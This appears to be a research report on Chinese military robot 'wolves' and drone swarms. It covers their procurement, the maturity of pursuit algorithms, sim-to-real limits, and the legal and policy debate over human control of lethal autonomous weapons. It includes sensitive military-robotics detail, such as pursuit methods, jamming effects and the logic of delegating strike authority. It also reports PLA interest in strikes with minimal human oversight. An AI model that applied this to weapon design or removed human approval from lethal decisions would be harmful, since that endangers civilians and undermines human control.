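The table doesn't fully support Younten's conclusion that the integration is "theatre-wide" and "not experimental but doctrinal". One of its nine entries concerns plans to distribute robot wolves, and another is a demonstration for Nepali soldiers. The entry for the 77th Group Army rests on one exercise by one brigade, out of about a dozen in a group army. There are also small inconsistencies. For the January 2025 supply exercise, the text says B1-class robots carried 25 to 40 kilograms, but the table names the much smaller Go2.

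Román García, in *The People's Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare*, an article in the *Canadian Army Journal*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the PLA's ground robots seem mostly confined to experimental training and that the army has tried many and dropped most of them. Its counterterrorism exercises have featured Hongshun Defense's Blood-Wing robot dog and DJI's RoboMaster S1, a small educational robot, but the PLA adopted neither. Román García thinks it may be waiting for better machines before ordering any in quantity.

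That article dates from 2025, so it predates much of the robot wolf footage. The wolves have since appeared with several formations over more than a year, which is a better record than Blood-Wing's. But Younten also cites research that many ordinary units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems, and nobody has published a count of the army's robots. The Zhuhai show now displays the wolves as part of a larger combat system, and the China.com post about them argues that this means they have truly entered service. An exhibition layout is poor evidence of that, particularly at a show where companies look for buyers.

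### Combining wolf packs with drone swarms

China South told state media that it plans to combine its wolf packs with aerial swarms, according to Inbox.lv. Inbox.lv's account doesn't include a completion date, the number of robots or how the two groups would communicate.

State media have since described robot dogs and drones as already working together. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) says the robots can make maps, share information in real time and coordinate with drones. Wu Peixin, a defense commentator quoted in the *China Daily* article, says the robots and drones together form a "three-dimensional reconnaissance and strike network". Younten also cites a 2025 state television report about a joint drill with a drone swarm and a robot wolf pack. According to the China.com post, a pack can have up to 30 networked robots.

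Viewers have seen drones and ground robots in the same exercise. The machines could be working together in at least two ways. A soldier might watch a drone's video, spot a gunman on a roof and steer a robot wolf around the building. Or the drone's software might identify the gunman and send the position to the wolf, which would change its route without human help. Only the second would be the kind of combined swarm that matters for pursuit, and the published descriptions don't establish that it has happened.

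### What the army has asked suppliers for

In a November 2024 tender, the PLA sought robot dogs that would use AI to look for threats as a group and to remove explosives. Reuters reviewed the tender for an October 2025 investigation, which the Taipei Times reprinted, but couldn't determine whether any company had fulfilled the tender.

This tender is for robots that search in groups, and Reuters's description of it includes no requirement for pursuit. Searching for mines is very different from pursuit because mines don't move. Four robots could search a field 40 meters wide by each taking a 10-meter lane and reporting what they find. They would need to know which lanes the others had covered, but they wouldn't have to predict a target's movements. However, the threats in the tender could include people, and a fuller text might specify what the robots should do if someone ran away.

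The clearer procurement requests for following a target are for aircraft. Reuters saw two dozen tenders and patents on using AI to help drones recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Separately, CSET, a Georgetown research center, reviewed thousands of PLA procurement requests from three years, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. It found plans for swarms of aerial drones that identify, track and attack targets together. It also found requirements for robot dogs, but The Decoder doesn't report that these included tracking or attacking as a group.

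Singleton and colleagues report that military institutions and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force responsible for internal security, have also sought support services for robot dogs through companies including Unitree. This support could range from repairs to training, and the requests suggest that these institutions already had robots or expected to get some.

### Unitree and the commercial suppliers

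China's army can draw on a large civilian industry. Besides Unitree, Singleton and colleagues name Qiteng Robotics, Yunshenchu and Shenhao Technology as companies developing four-legged robots "explicitly or implicitly" for military tasks. Chinese companies also account for nearly 80% of world sales of lidar, the laser scanners that many robots use to map their surroundings. A weapons maker that designs its own robot dog can therefore still buy many of the parts cheaply in China.

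Unitree's AS2-W, presented around the start of August 2026, has a wheel at the end of each leg and uses Nvidia hardware. Udinmwen (2026), in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reports that an armed version had appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia a few weeks earlier. If so, soldiers had the robot before its public launch, which would be hard to explain as an ordinary purchase. The robot in the drills may instead have been a similar-looking model. Udinmwen also calls this commercial product a "robot wolf", so the name no longer reliably distinguishes the state-built weapon from Unitree's robots.

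In October 2022, Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in an open letter pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. State media have nevertheless released pictures of armed Unitree robots in PLA drills. The company didn't answer Reuters' questions about its work with the PLA.

Both the pledge and the pictures could be genuine. Anyone can buy a Go2, and a university or defense contractor could bolt a rifle to it without Unitree's help. Younten says that Unitree has confirmed supplying PLA formations through universities with military links, but he takes this claim from another author and doesn't quote the company. Unitree didn't answer when Reuters asked it directly, so the question remains open.

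Other Chinese companies are much more open about such work. *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Feng, 2026) counts Unitree among the civilian exhibitors at Beijing's World Robot Conference in August 2026. Several other companies presented robots for security and military work, including patrolling industrial sites, restraining suspects and loading missiles onto aircraft.

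### The nearest thing to a chase

TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026) gives the closest description of pursuit. Summarizing CCTV footage, the Hong Kong broadcaster reports that more than 100 robot wolves stealthily approached and encircled enemies in a simulated urban battle, then fired at targets. This is encirclement in the ordinary sense, and the robots may have divided the positions among themselves.

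But TVB News doesn't say whether the enemies moved, and surrounding a fixed position is far easier than trapping someone who runs. It also doesn't say who chose the robots' positions. In the documentary that CCTV broadcast that month, one soldier directed a group, which would be enough to produce the same scene. CGTN mentioned teamwork, maps and precise strikes the same day, but not encirclement, so that may be TVB News' own reading of the pictures. The figure of 100 robots is also hard to check. If the limit of 30 per pack is right, there would have to be at least four packs.

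The Chinese internet company Tencent is researching the missing ability, pursuit-evasion, at its Robotics X laboratory, according to Singleton and colleagues. They consider the research directly applicable to the PLA's unmanned systems but don't report that any of it runs on a military robot.

The only evidence that animals inspired these machines is their name. *China Daily* says that the engineers "dubbed" them robotic wolves. Chinese military writers often name weapons after animals that live in groups. A 2024 headline in the state-run *Global Times*, cited by Singleton and colleagues, compared unmanned aircraft to bees, ground robots to wolves and unmanned vessels to sharks. The usual Chinese term for a drone swarm, *fengqun*, means a swarm of bees.

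The three types of robot wolf divide the work according to their equipment. One has sensors, one has a gun and one carries supplies, a role that real wolf packs don't have. This division of work may be why "pack" seemed appropriate, but the China.com post that compares the robots to a wolf pack adds that they are more like an assembly line that can walk and fight. The Beihang study that used data on where wolves stand during a hunt was about drones, and no published source connects it to the robot wolves.

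## How far has animal-inspired pursuit gone beyond simulation?

Published work on animal-inspired pursuit has barely gone beyond simulation. The Chinese drone methods that copy how hawks and wolves hunt and the route planners that use the coyote optimization algorithm have run only in simulation, as far as anyone has reported. Physical robot dogs have chased moving targets, but mostly with learned behavior that doesn't copy an animal. The clearest test took place in a small arena at less than walking speed, with cameras tracking every robot.

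### A scale of maturity

Progress falls roughly into six stages. In the first, a search method finds good answers on mathematical test functions. The second is simulation, in which a program controls simulated machines or plans routes for them. Laboratory tests use physical robots in a prepared room. In a field trial, engineers test the robots outdoors or in a building they haven't specially equipped. In a military exercise, soldiers use them. In the last stage, deployment, ordinary units have the robots and would take them to war.

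| Line of work | Furthest stage shown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote route planning | Simulation | Chen and Meng planned simulated routes and reported no flights |
| Hawk and dove drones | Simulation | The published tests involve simulated aircraft |
| Wolf-pack containment | Simulation | Zhang, Duan and Fan tested their model only on a computer |
| Robot wolves | Military exercise | Several army formations have used them in drills |

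The robot wolves rank highest for walking, scouting and shooting, but they have no known rank for pursuit. The order of the stages is only rough, because a scripted exercise can be easier than a laboratory test with an opponent that is trying to get away.

Pursuit methods that don't copy animals have gone further. Two outdoor experiments count as field trials. In one, drones from Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus closed in on an evader, although the evader helped by sharing its position. In the other, described in *Cooperative Circumnavigation for Multi-Quadrotor Systems via Onboard Sensing* (2025), three drones used their own sensors to surround a moving robot dog, a Unitree Go1 that an operator steered by remote control. When the researchers simulated the failure of one drone, the other two moved to opposite sides of the target.

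### Robot dogs that chase something

*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of pursuit on four legs. (This isn't the Li whose team flew the drones in Shenzhen.) The researchers, several of them at Chinese universities, had three robot dogs try to catch two others in an arena 6 meters wide and 8 meters long. The pursuers moved at 0.3 meters per second and the evaders at 0.6, less than half a normal walking pace. A pursuer caught an evader by getting within 65 centimeters of it, so three pursuers in a row could block 3.9 meters of the arena's 6-meter width.

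Fifty motion-capture cameras measured every robot's position, so the robots didn't have to find each other. A central computer calculated where each pursuer should go and sent it commands ten times a second. A separate learned program on each robot controlled its legs.

The pursuers succeeded in 57.2% of trials with one obstacle in a familiar layout and 62.6% with three obstacles in unfamiliar layouts, probably because the extra obstacles created more corners in which to trap an evader. Collisions occurred in 39.6% and 33.0% of trials, respectively. If no trial counted as both a catch and a collision, about 4% ended some other way, such as by running out of time, so collisions were a bigger problem for the pursuers than being outrun. The same method did better with small drones, which caught their targets in roughly 73% and 85% of trials.

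It's unclear whether these percentages come from physical robots. Li and colleagues report that their program worked on the robot dogs without further training, but they give no separate count of physical catches. Some of their other drone tests list average chases of well over 1,000 steps, but at ten steps per second, the 100-second time limit allows only 1,000. At least some of the reported figures must therefore come from runs with different timing, most likely simulations.

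The study was mainly about cooperation between pursuers that had not trained together. The program trained most often with the teammates that cooperated worst, and in the tests the number of pursuers could change during a chase. This would be useful to an army, which loses robots and has to replace them.

One of the unfamiliar teammates followed a hand-written rule based on research into how groups chase. It headed for the evader and veered away from nearby obstacles and pursuers. In 50 trials it caught one evader 98% of the time, compared with 78% and 80% for two teammates that relied partly on learning, and 62% for one that simply chased the evader by itself. Li and colleagues say that hand-written pursuit rules in general are inspired mainly by how animals hunt. If this teammate also took part in the physical tests, it would be the closest known case of an animal-style rule steering a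 robot dog in a chase, though the rule doesn't model any particular species.

Herding is a related problem in which robots steer a target to a chosen place instead of catching it. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which two Unitree Go2-W robots, which have wheels on the ends of their legs, guided a small wheeled robot that played the sheep. The room measured 8 by 5 meters, and motion-capture cameras again supplied the positions. The same pair also had to push a 6-kilogram box together and get through a doorway too narrow for both at once. The herding task seems to have been one of several exercises in cooperation rather than a study of sheepdogs.

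Robots can move much faster over a short distance. In *Spatiotemporal Agility* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a robot dog caught thrown tennis balls that landed up to 2 meters away after 0.8 to 1.2 seconds in the air. To cover the full 2 meters in that time, the robot has to average about 1.7 to 2.5 meters per second, at least five times the speed of the pursuers in the arena. A camera near the thrower tracked the ball, and a program predicted where and when it would land. The robot received both predictions and had to reach that spot on time. Giving it a place and a time worked better than the usual method of telling it how fast to go.

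The ball-catching robot solved part of the interception problem by running to where the target would be, but a ball in flight can't change course the way a person running away can.

Other robot dogs have used their own cameras to follow people, who usually weren't trying to escape. *TrackVLA* (2025) compared a robot dog with the DJI Flip, a small commercial drone that can track a person. Each made ten attempts at each of three difficulty levels. Both succeeded every time in the open. The drone's success rate fell to 70% when walls blocked its view and 50% when the target moved fast, while the robot dog did considerably better at both levels. Ten attempts per level are too few to measure the gap precisely. A drone that succeeds 75% of the time on average would have about an 8% chance of succeeding in five or fewer of ten attempts.

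*DobotTrack* (2026) describes a robot dog that follows a chosen person outdoors among other pedestrians. The robot stores information about the person's appearance and position, which helps when someone briefly blocks its view. The paper presents its physical trials as examples and gives no success rate, so the trials show that the robot can do this but not how often it succeeds.

In these experiments, robot dogs pursued targets only in the laboratory but followed cooperative people in field trials. None of the experiments combined a fast target trying to escape, unprepared ground, and a robot that has to find the target by itself, as a military chase would.

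### What gets harder on a real robot

In the Journal's article, Justin Bradley described the main difficulty as getting animal-based algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat. That difficulty includes what engineers call the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a method that works in simulation runs on physical machines. A simulator always simplifies the world, and a program can come to depend on the simplifications.

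Friction is a good example. The tightest turn that a robot can make without sliding depends on its speed, in meters per second, and on how well its feet grip the ground:

minimum turning radius = speed² / (friction coefficient × 9.8)

At its advertised top speed of about 4.2 meters per second, a robot wolf would need a turning radius of about 2.2 meters on dry pavement with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 4.5 meters on wet ground with a coefficient of 0.4. A program trained only on dry ground would start the turn too late on wet ground and slide wide while its target ran around the corner. Slow laboratory chases can hardly reveal this problem, because at the 0.3 meters per second of the pursuers in the arena, the radius is only about a centimeter.

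The usual remedy is to vary the simulator's conditions, so that the program can't depend on any one set of them. Zhu and colleagues trained their ball catcher with friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.25, changed the robot's mass by up to a kilogram and its motor strength by up to 10%, and pushed it occasionally. Their robot then lost less performance outside the simulator than the version that followed speed commands. But variation helps most with conditions the designers included, and wet ground with a friction coefficient of 0.4 would fall outside the range used in training.

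The gap between simulation and reality is wider for teams of robots than for single robots. Li and colleagues point out that a robot in a team has to cope with teammates whose behavior it can't predict, as well as an uncertain environment. If one pursuer slips, its neighbor may have to change course, and that may leave an opening that didn't exist in any simulated chase.

A further risk of learned pursuit is that a program rewarded for winning will use whatever works in the simulator, even if it wouldn't work on a real robot. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), simulated robots learned tag by playing against each other on flat ground, and they often moved strangely. Some of these movements may be good tactics, but others may exploit errors in how the simulator handles contact, and the researchers haven't yet determined which are which.

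The researchers didn't try the game on physical robots because two robots could collide at speed, repeated falls would wear out the hardware, and feet would grip differently during lunges and dives. Each robot would also have to estimate its opponent's position and movement from its own sensors. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes similar trouble expected from noisy sensors and outside disturbances in the move from simulation to real drones.

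#### A target that hides

Motion-capture cameras remove the hardest part of many chases, knowing where the target is after it goes around a corner. In *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation* (2026), a robot followed people through corridors and used a map to estimate where a person had gone. During the crowded trials, it lost sight of its target seven times, for 1 to 7 seconds. It found the target again in five of those cases (71.4%), taking up to 10 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 14 meters in 10 seconds, and someone running from a robot could easily cover 40. The map helped because the robot could rule out places with no corridor, but a robot that enters an enemy's building may not have a map.

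Even a visible target can be hard to tell from other people. In one of the more difficult scenes in *USS* (2026), a study of a robot that follows people indoors, two people wore black tops and differed only in their trousers, so a description in words could point the robot to the wrong person. This confusion would be much more common with soldiers in the same army, who wear the same uniform from head to foot.

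The PLA lacks many of the datasets it would need to train AI to recognize military targets, such as classified pictures of enemy equipment and the signals that different radars emit, according to The Decoder's account of an essay by three Georgetown researchers. A robot trained on civilian pictures might follow a person well but fail to recognize a camouflaged vehicle.

#### Radio, rough ground and batteries

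A central computer that directs every pursuer works well in a laboratory, but it makes the whole team depend on radio. If jamming cuts the link for one second while a target runs at 4 meters per second, the target will be 4 meters from its last known position when the link returns, about six times the distance that counted as a catch in the arena. Robots with their own sensors and computers can continue without the link, but they still need a way to keep from all choosing the same side of the target.

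Rough ground is less of a problem than it was, at least for a robot that only has to reach a fixed destination. *UEREBot* (2026) reports 200 trials of a Unitree Go2 indoors and outdoors, including on grass, slopes and steps. The robot used its own laser scanner and camera to dodge thrown balls, fast-approaching pedestrians and pokes from a stick. Dodging is closer to an evader's skill than a pursuer's, but a pursuer needs the same balance and quick reactions.

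Moving fast over broken ground remains difficult for robot dogs. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) describes tests of a fast robot called Raibo, including some with rubber feet sanded to make them slip. In simulation, the robot landed stably on its next foothold more than 90% of the time, even when its map showed the ground 5 centimeters too low or 12 centimeters too high. The physical robot's feet landed noticeably further from their intended spots after it jumped a 1.3-meter gap and after it stepped on sloping surfaces. A pursuing robot would have to choose footholds like these while also watching its target.

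Battery life limits a robot dog's computing as well as its running. In the *USS* experiments, an onboard controller handled the robot's walking, but a separate server with an RTX 4090 graphics card processed its images and calculated where it should go. That card can draw about 450 watts, enough on its own to drain a small robot dog's battery of roughly 430 watt-hours in under an hour. Robots can carry more efficient computers, but these generally have to run smaller or slower models. Makers' figures of two hours or more for Chinese military robots don't show how long the machines last at top speed.

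### What patents and purchase requests add

The PLA may be further along than the published experiments suggest, because armies keep some of their best work secret. Patents and purchase requests are another way to check, though they are better evidence of what the PLA is interested in than of what it has achieved.

The Journal counted at least 930 Chinese patent filings on swarm intelligence, compared with about 60 in the United States. Before granting a patent, an examiner checks that the idea is new, not obvious and described well enough for a specialist to carry it out, but doesn't normally ask to see a working machine. Beihang's 2021 patent on drone combat, for example, illustrates its method with a computer simulation. Inbox.lv reports that the hawk and dove research earned a patent, which puts it a step beyond most of the 930 filings if those are only applications.

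The two totals may also count different things. In Inbox.lv's version, the Chinese figure covers applications by defense contractors, military institutes and universities with military links, while the American figure covers "patents". If that means granted patents, the American count leaves out all pending applications. US law also lets applicants keep an application unpublished until the patent is granted, as long as they don't seek patents abroad, and a company can keep its software secret instead of patenting it. "Swarm intelligence" is also a broad label. It would include a drone that hunts other drones, and it might also include a coyote algorithm for running a power grid.

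Chinese institutions have had strong incentives to file patents. Local governments subsidized patents for many years. If a filing cost 3,000 yuan and the subsidy was 5,000, the applicant made 2,000 yuan even if nobody used the invention. Universities have counted patents when deciding on promotions, and patents help a company qualify as a high-tech enterprise, which cuts its income tax rate from 25% to 15%. In 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidizing applications that year and to phase out the remaining patent subsidies by 2025. Subsidies were shrinking during the years the Journal counted, so the other incentives probably mattered more. These incentives make a ratio of about 15 to 1 a poor measure of a technical lead, though they exist in every field and so don't mean that interest in swarms is fake.

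*PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), a report by the American research organization CNA that looks at more than patent counts, concludes that China has largely lagged behind the leading military powers in uncrewed systems, particularly in research on autonomous and semi-autonomous drone swarms. Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 show an intention to speed up. China's lag is compatible with the Journal's numbers, because a country trying to catch up may well file more patents than the country ahead of it.

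The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) examined inventions more directly in its 2023 *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions*, which covers China's capacity for innovation in swarms and the tactics and missions they might be used for. The survey's opening examples show very different things. One is a drone light show in Guangzhou, which required many aircraft to fly precisely but not to respond to an enemy. Another is a 2022 Chinese press report of drones that could launch from the aircraft carrier *Shandong* and form a swarm. The most relevant to pursuit is a field test, filmed in 2022, years before the Journal's article, in which a swarm from Zhejiang University followed a stand-in target through a bamboo forest.

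A later CASI report drew on Chinese academic papers. According to FlightGlobal, it found that the PLA had not yet fully achieved either drone swarms or teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and was still some way from fielding them broadly. CASI considered swarms more mature and more likely to appear in a near-term conflict.

Purchase requests reflect the army's own plans more closely than a university's patents do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is based on a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, all at CSET, translated the documents with a language model and then read a large subset themselves.

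Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among the PLA requests they reviewed. Most had relatively small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, so they think the PLA is trying out prototypes and may not expect much from each one. This is a sensible way to find out quickly what works, but it also means that hundreds of requests could produce only a few useful systems. The PLA seems to be looking for suppliers outside the traditional defense industry, although many requests exclude companies less than three years old.

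Several of the PLA's requests were for technology that could help overcome obstacles to pursuit. It sought algorithms to counter jamming, ways to pass data within swarms of different kinds of machines, and software to follow moving objects by combining video from several viewpoints. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometers). These requests suggest that the PLA hadn't already solved these problems, though it may have wanted cheaper or better versions of technology it already had.

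The study can't show how far the PLA has got with robot dogs, because Probasco and colleagues largely left out requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. They also acknowledge that a request doesn't show whether a supplier delivered anything that worked. CSET has also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts that China awarded in the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request because the army has chosen a supplier, but the supplier may still fail. Dividing the awards by the requests wouldn't give a success rate, since the two studies may have selected their documents differently.

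### One soldier and 200 drones

The best-known Chinese demonstration of a large swarm took place at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. On January 20, 2026, four days before the Journal's article, CCTV disclosed details of a test in which a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng's (2026) account of the broadcast in *PLA Watch*, the system uses AI and data links to launch many drones in a short time. Its algorithms then divide up the tasks, and the drones can switch between reconnaissance, diversion and attack.

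One person can't steer 200 drones individually, so software must do much of the work, but it may do some or all of that work before takeoff. In a light show, one operator can launch hundreds of drones because a computer worked out every path beforehand. The number of drones per soldier therefore doesn't show whether the drones were making decisions.

The claim about dividing up tasks is more significant. Suppose drone A is 2 kilometers from one target and 3 from another, while drone B is 3 kilometers from the first and 8 from the second. If A takes the nearer target, B has to fly 8 kilometers and the total is 10. If A takes the second target and B the first, the total is 6. Software can find a better arrangement for 200 drones far faster than a person can, and can search again when a drone crashes or a new target appears.

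This target assignment is a real but narrow form of autonomy. A computer on the ground could do all of it and send the results to the drones over the data links, though the swarm would then be as exposed to jamming as the centrally controlled robot dogs. It also works equally well for stationary targets, because assigning a drone to a truck is a separate problem from following the truck when it turns off the road.

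As with the robot dogs, footage can't settle how far animal-inspired pursuit has gone beyond simulation. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, warned that China's disclosures about its weapons may be signals to other countries, or even misdirection.

A more convincing test would introduce changes the planners couldn't have prepared for. Observers could move the targets after launch, remove 20 drones in flight or cut the data links, then measure how many targets the swarm still reached. Li and colleagues did a small version of this when they changed the number of pursuers during a chase. Morris and colleagues' account of the CCTV broadcast includes no moving target, jamming or success rate. On the scale, the test therefore counts as a field trial of launching and coordinating drones, but pursuit remains unproven.

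Large groups of attack drones have meanwhile become a regular part of training. On January 4, CCTV showed a navy unit using missiles and other interceptors to defend itself against several waves of drones flying very low over the sea. Morris and colleagues consider it most noteworthy that the PLA, which once held one-off exercises, now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements. Such attacks can be dangerous without much autonomy, because a defender can run out of missiles even if every drone follows a fixed route.

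## Who would decide whether a pursuing robot attacks?

The maker of China's robot wolves says a person would decide, because the robots wait for permission before they fire. The Chinese government has repeatedly promised human control over weapons. But it has proposed banning only a very narrow class of weapons, and a robot that chases and shoots people without anyone's approval could easily fall outside that ban. Human control is also harder to keep during a chase, since the radio link may fail and the person being chased may stop being a lawful target.

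### Following, continuing alone and firing

Suppose a robot wolf is guarding an ammunition depot at night when a man at the fence turns and runs. An operator or the robot's software has to decide whether the robot should follow him. Software could make this decision without killing anyone, but an armed robot chasing the man is itself a threat and will affect what he does next.

The man runs behind a warehouse, and jamming or the walls cut the radio link. The robot could stop, go back to where it last had a signal, or carry on alone. Its designers or operators have to decide this beforehand, since nobody can send it an order without the link. At 4 meters per second, 30 seconds of pursuit would take the robot 120 meters, perhaps out of the depot and into a street full of civilians.

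A weapon with a "human in the loop" waits for a person's approval before it attacks. With a "human on the loop" it attacks unless someone stops it, and with a "human out of the loop" nobody can intervene. *PLA Daily*, the PLA's official newspaper, uses the same three terms (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). If the link to the operator fails, a robot that needs approval can keep following the person it is pursuing but can't shoot, while a robot that needs only the absence of a veto can still shoot, and the operator can't stop it.

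A commander could also give approval in advance, for example by allowing the robot to shoot anyone carrying a weapon inside the fence before dawn. A person would then have made a decision, but without seeing the man or knowing why he was there. Governments disagree about whether this is enough human control.

The PLA's official dictionary has defined "AI weapon" since at least 2011. According to Kania, the definition covers weapons that use AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", so a single machine would carry out every step in the depot example. As of 2020, Kania had found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully fit this definition.

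### The law on people who run away

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Armies may not attack civilians who aren't taking a direct part in the fighting, and the protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat them as one. Seeing the person run away does little to remove that doubt. Suppose 95 of the 100 people in a neighborhood are civilians, and an armed robot walks in. If 90% of the civilians and 60% of the fighters run, about 97% of the people running are civilians. These numbers are invented, but almost anyone would run from an armed robot, so software that treated running as a sign that someone is a fighter would often be wrong.

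Fleeing doesn't generally give a soldier legal protection from attack either, because a retreating soldier can return to fight. A soldier is protected once they clearly show an intention to surrender or are too badly wounded or sick to fight back, provided they also stop fighting and don't try to escape. A soldier who limps away with a rifle may therefore still be a lawful target, but one who collapses unconscious is not.

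Pursuit tends to cause these changes, because people who are being chased get tired, fall, drop their weapons or end up cornered with their hands up. A program trained with rewards for closing the distance, as the pursuing drones in Shenzhen were, would register all of this as progress, since a target that stops moving is easier to catch. The robot would need separate software to recognize a surrender, and the soldier would have to guess which gestures it could recognize.

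Human approval solves only part of this problem. If an operator approves a shot and the robot needs another five seconds to get a clear line of fire, the soldier has time to drop the rifle and kneel. The law requires attackers to call off an attack once it is apparent that the target is protected, so someone has to keep watching until the robot fires. Human soldiers also make mistakes about surrender, and unlike a robot, they may fear being shot while they wait to be sure.

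### What China has told the United Nations

China announced in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did so in a UN group of experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Chinese delegation listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind, which Kania sets out:

| Characteristic | What it means | Would a robot wolf that hunts alone have it? |
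|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Only if nobody supervises any part of the task |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, if it has a working off switch |
| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, if it selects its targets at all |
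| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and exceeds human expectations | No, if its software stays fixed after training |

Almost no weapon meets a definition that requires all five characteristics. Kania points out that no military seems to want a weapon it can't switch off, and that indiscriminate weapons already violate the laws of war. The definition therefore leaves out the systems that most armies, including the PLA, are developing.

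China used the five characteristics again in a 2022 working paper for the same UN process, to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other systems acceptable if they stayed under human control, complied with the laws of war and allowed people to suspend them at any time. This position is more serious than the 2018 definition alone, but it leaves a gap between the two categories. A robot that keeps pursuing targets after its radio link fails is not acceptable by this standard, because nobody can suspend it. It isn't clearly unacceptable either, since it may choose its targets carefully and its operators could stop it once the link came back.

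Chinese diplomats have continued to support a treaty, calling in October 2019 for a legally binding agreement "to prevent automated killing by machines". The following month the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out targeted strikes. Kania suspects that China wants credit for supporting a ban while developing a wide range of autonomous weapons. The narrow definition makes this suspicion reasonable, though other major powers have been just as unwilling to limit themselves.

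The government's statements at home are broader and vaguer. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized American military use of AI and warned against giving algorithms power over life and death. China Daily (2026) reported that he said people must control all relevant weapon systems. QQ News published the statement in Chinese and English, but only the English version includes this clause. In the Chinese text, he calls for military AI to be "led by people" (*you ren zhudao*). An officer who gives a swarm its task could be said to lead it even if he approves none of its shots. A translator may simply have added the English clause, so the difference isn't good evidence of a hidden policy.

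### The argument inside the PLA

The PLA theorists who predicted in October 2024 that unmanned systems would become the main combat force didn't thereby settle who would order them to fire. Their prediction does make individual human approval less practical. So does a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article that McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarizes. Its authors propose winning by sheer numbers of drones, and cite Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War:

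fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

The formula assumes that every unit can attack any enemy unit. If 200 drones fight 100, the larger side has four times the strength, so each drone on the smaller side would have to be four times as good to match it. But one operator who needs ten seconds to check each target would take more than half an hour to approve 200 attacks. An army that relies on numbers therefore has a strong incentive to approve attacks in batches, or to let the drones choose their own targets.

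Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading Chinese defense journal that AI should automate decision-making in real time, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). In the same issue, a group of military scholars made a much less ambitious proposal to use algorithms to help commanders process information and make plans. Neither article, as InternetUA describes it, specifies whether a machine may decide to kill someone.

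*PLA Daily* still insists that commanders have the final say. Lim searched its articles for phrases that leave the final decision or responsibility with a person, and found them in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's coverage of AI grew by a smaller proportion, from 967 articles to 2,513. Its main argument is that only a human commander can bear the responsibility for war. As Lim acknowledges, counting phrases in an official newspaper shows what the PLA is willing to commit to in public, not what its officers believe.

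#### Giving junior officers more freedom

A related debate is whether frontline officers should need approval before attacking. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) counts at least four *PLA Daily* articles since July 30 that favor giving them more freedom. An October 18 commentary by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that troops in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". They proposed automatically widening a frontline unit's authority under a sudden threat and narrowing it afterward. Large campaigns would stay under central command.

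On November 2, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute described Delta, the software that Ukrainian units use to share information about targets. Ukrainian troops can strike without further approval if the target is inside their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. The article ran on the newspaper's page about foreign militaries, so it describes what Ukraine does more than it proposes what China should do.

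These articles are about officers, but programmers could turn the same conditions into rules for a robot. A rule such as "attack inside this area if your superior has already authorized it" is easy to write as software. It is harder to make a robot notice what an officer would notice without being told, such as that the person in the area is a farmer.

DroneXL reports that American analysts doubt the Communist Party will let officers decide. A party committee oversees the major decisions in each PLA unit, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, adds that PLA culture discourages innovation and departures from high-level directives. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German institute SWP, similarly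 describes decision-making as extremely centralized in Xi Jinping's hands.

The implications for machines are less clear. A party that doesn't trust its officers may be even less willing to trust a robot, especially one whose behavior comes from training and is hard to predict. But software has no political ambitions, and the leadership could approve its rules in advance. Lim thinks distrust of commanders is one reason for the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. By early 2026, Xi had removed five of the six officers he appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the armed forces. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice about an article in *The Diplomat*, describes a PLA push to let AI make battlefield decisions, with minimal human oversight of strikes.

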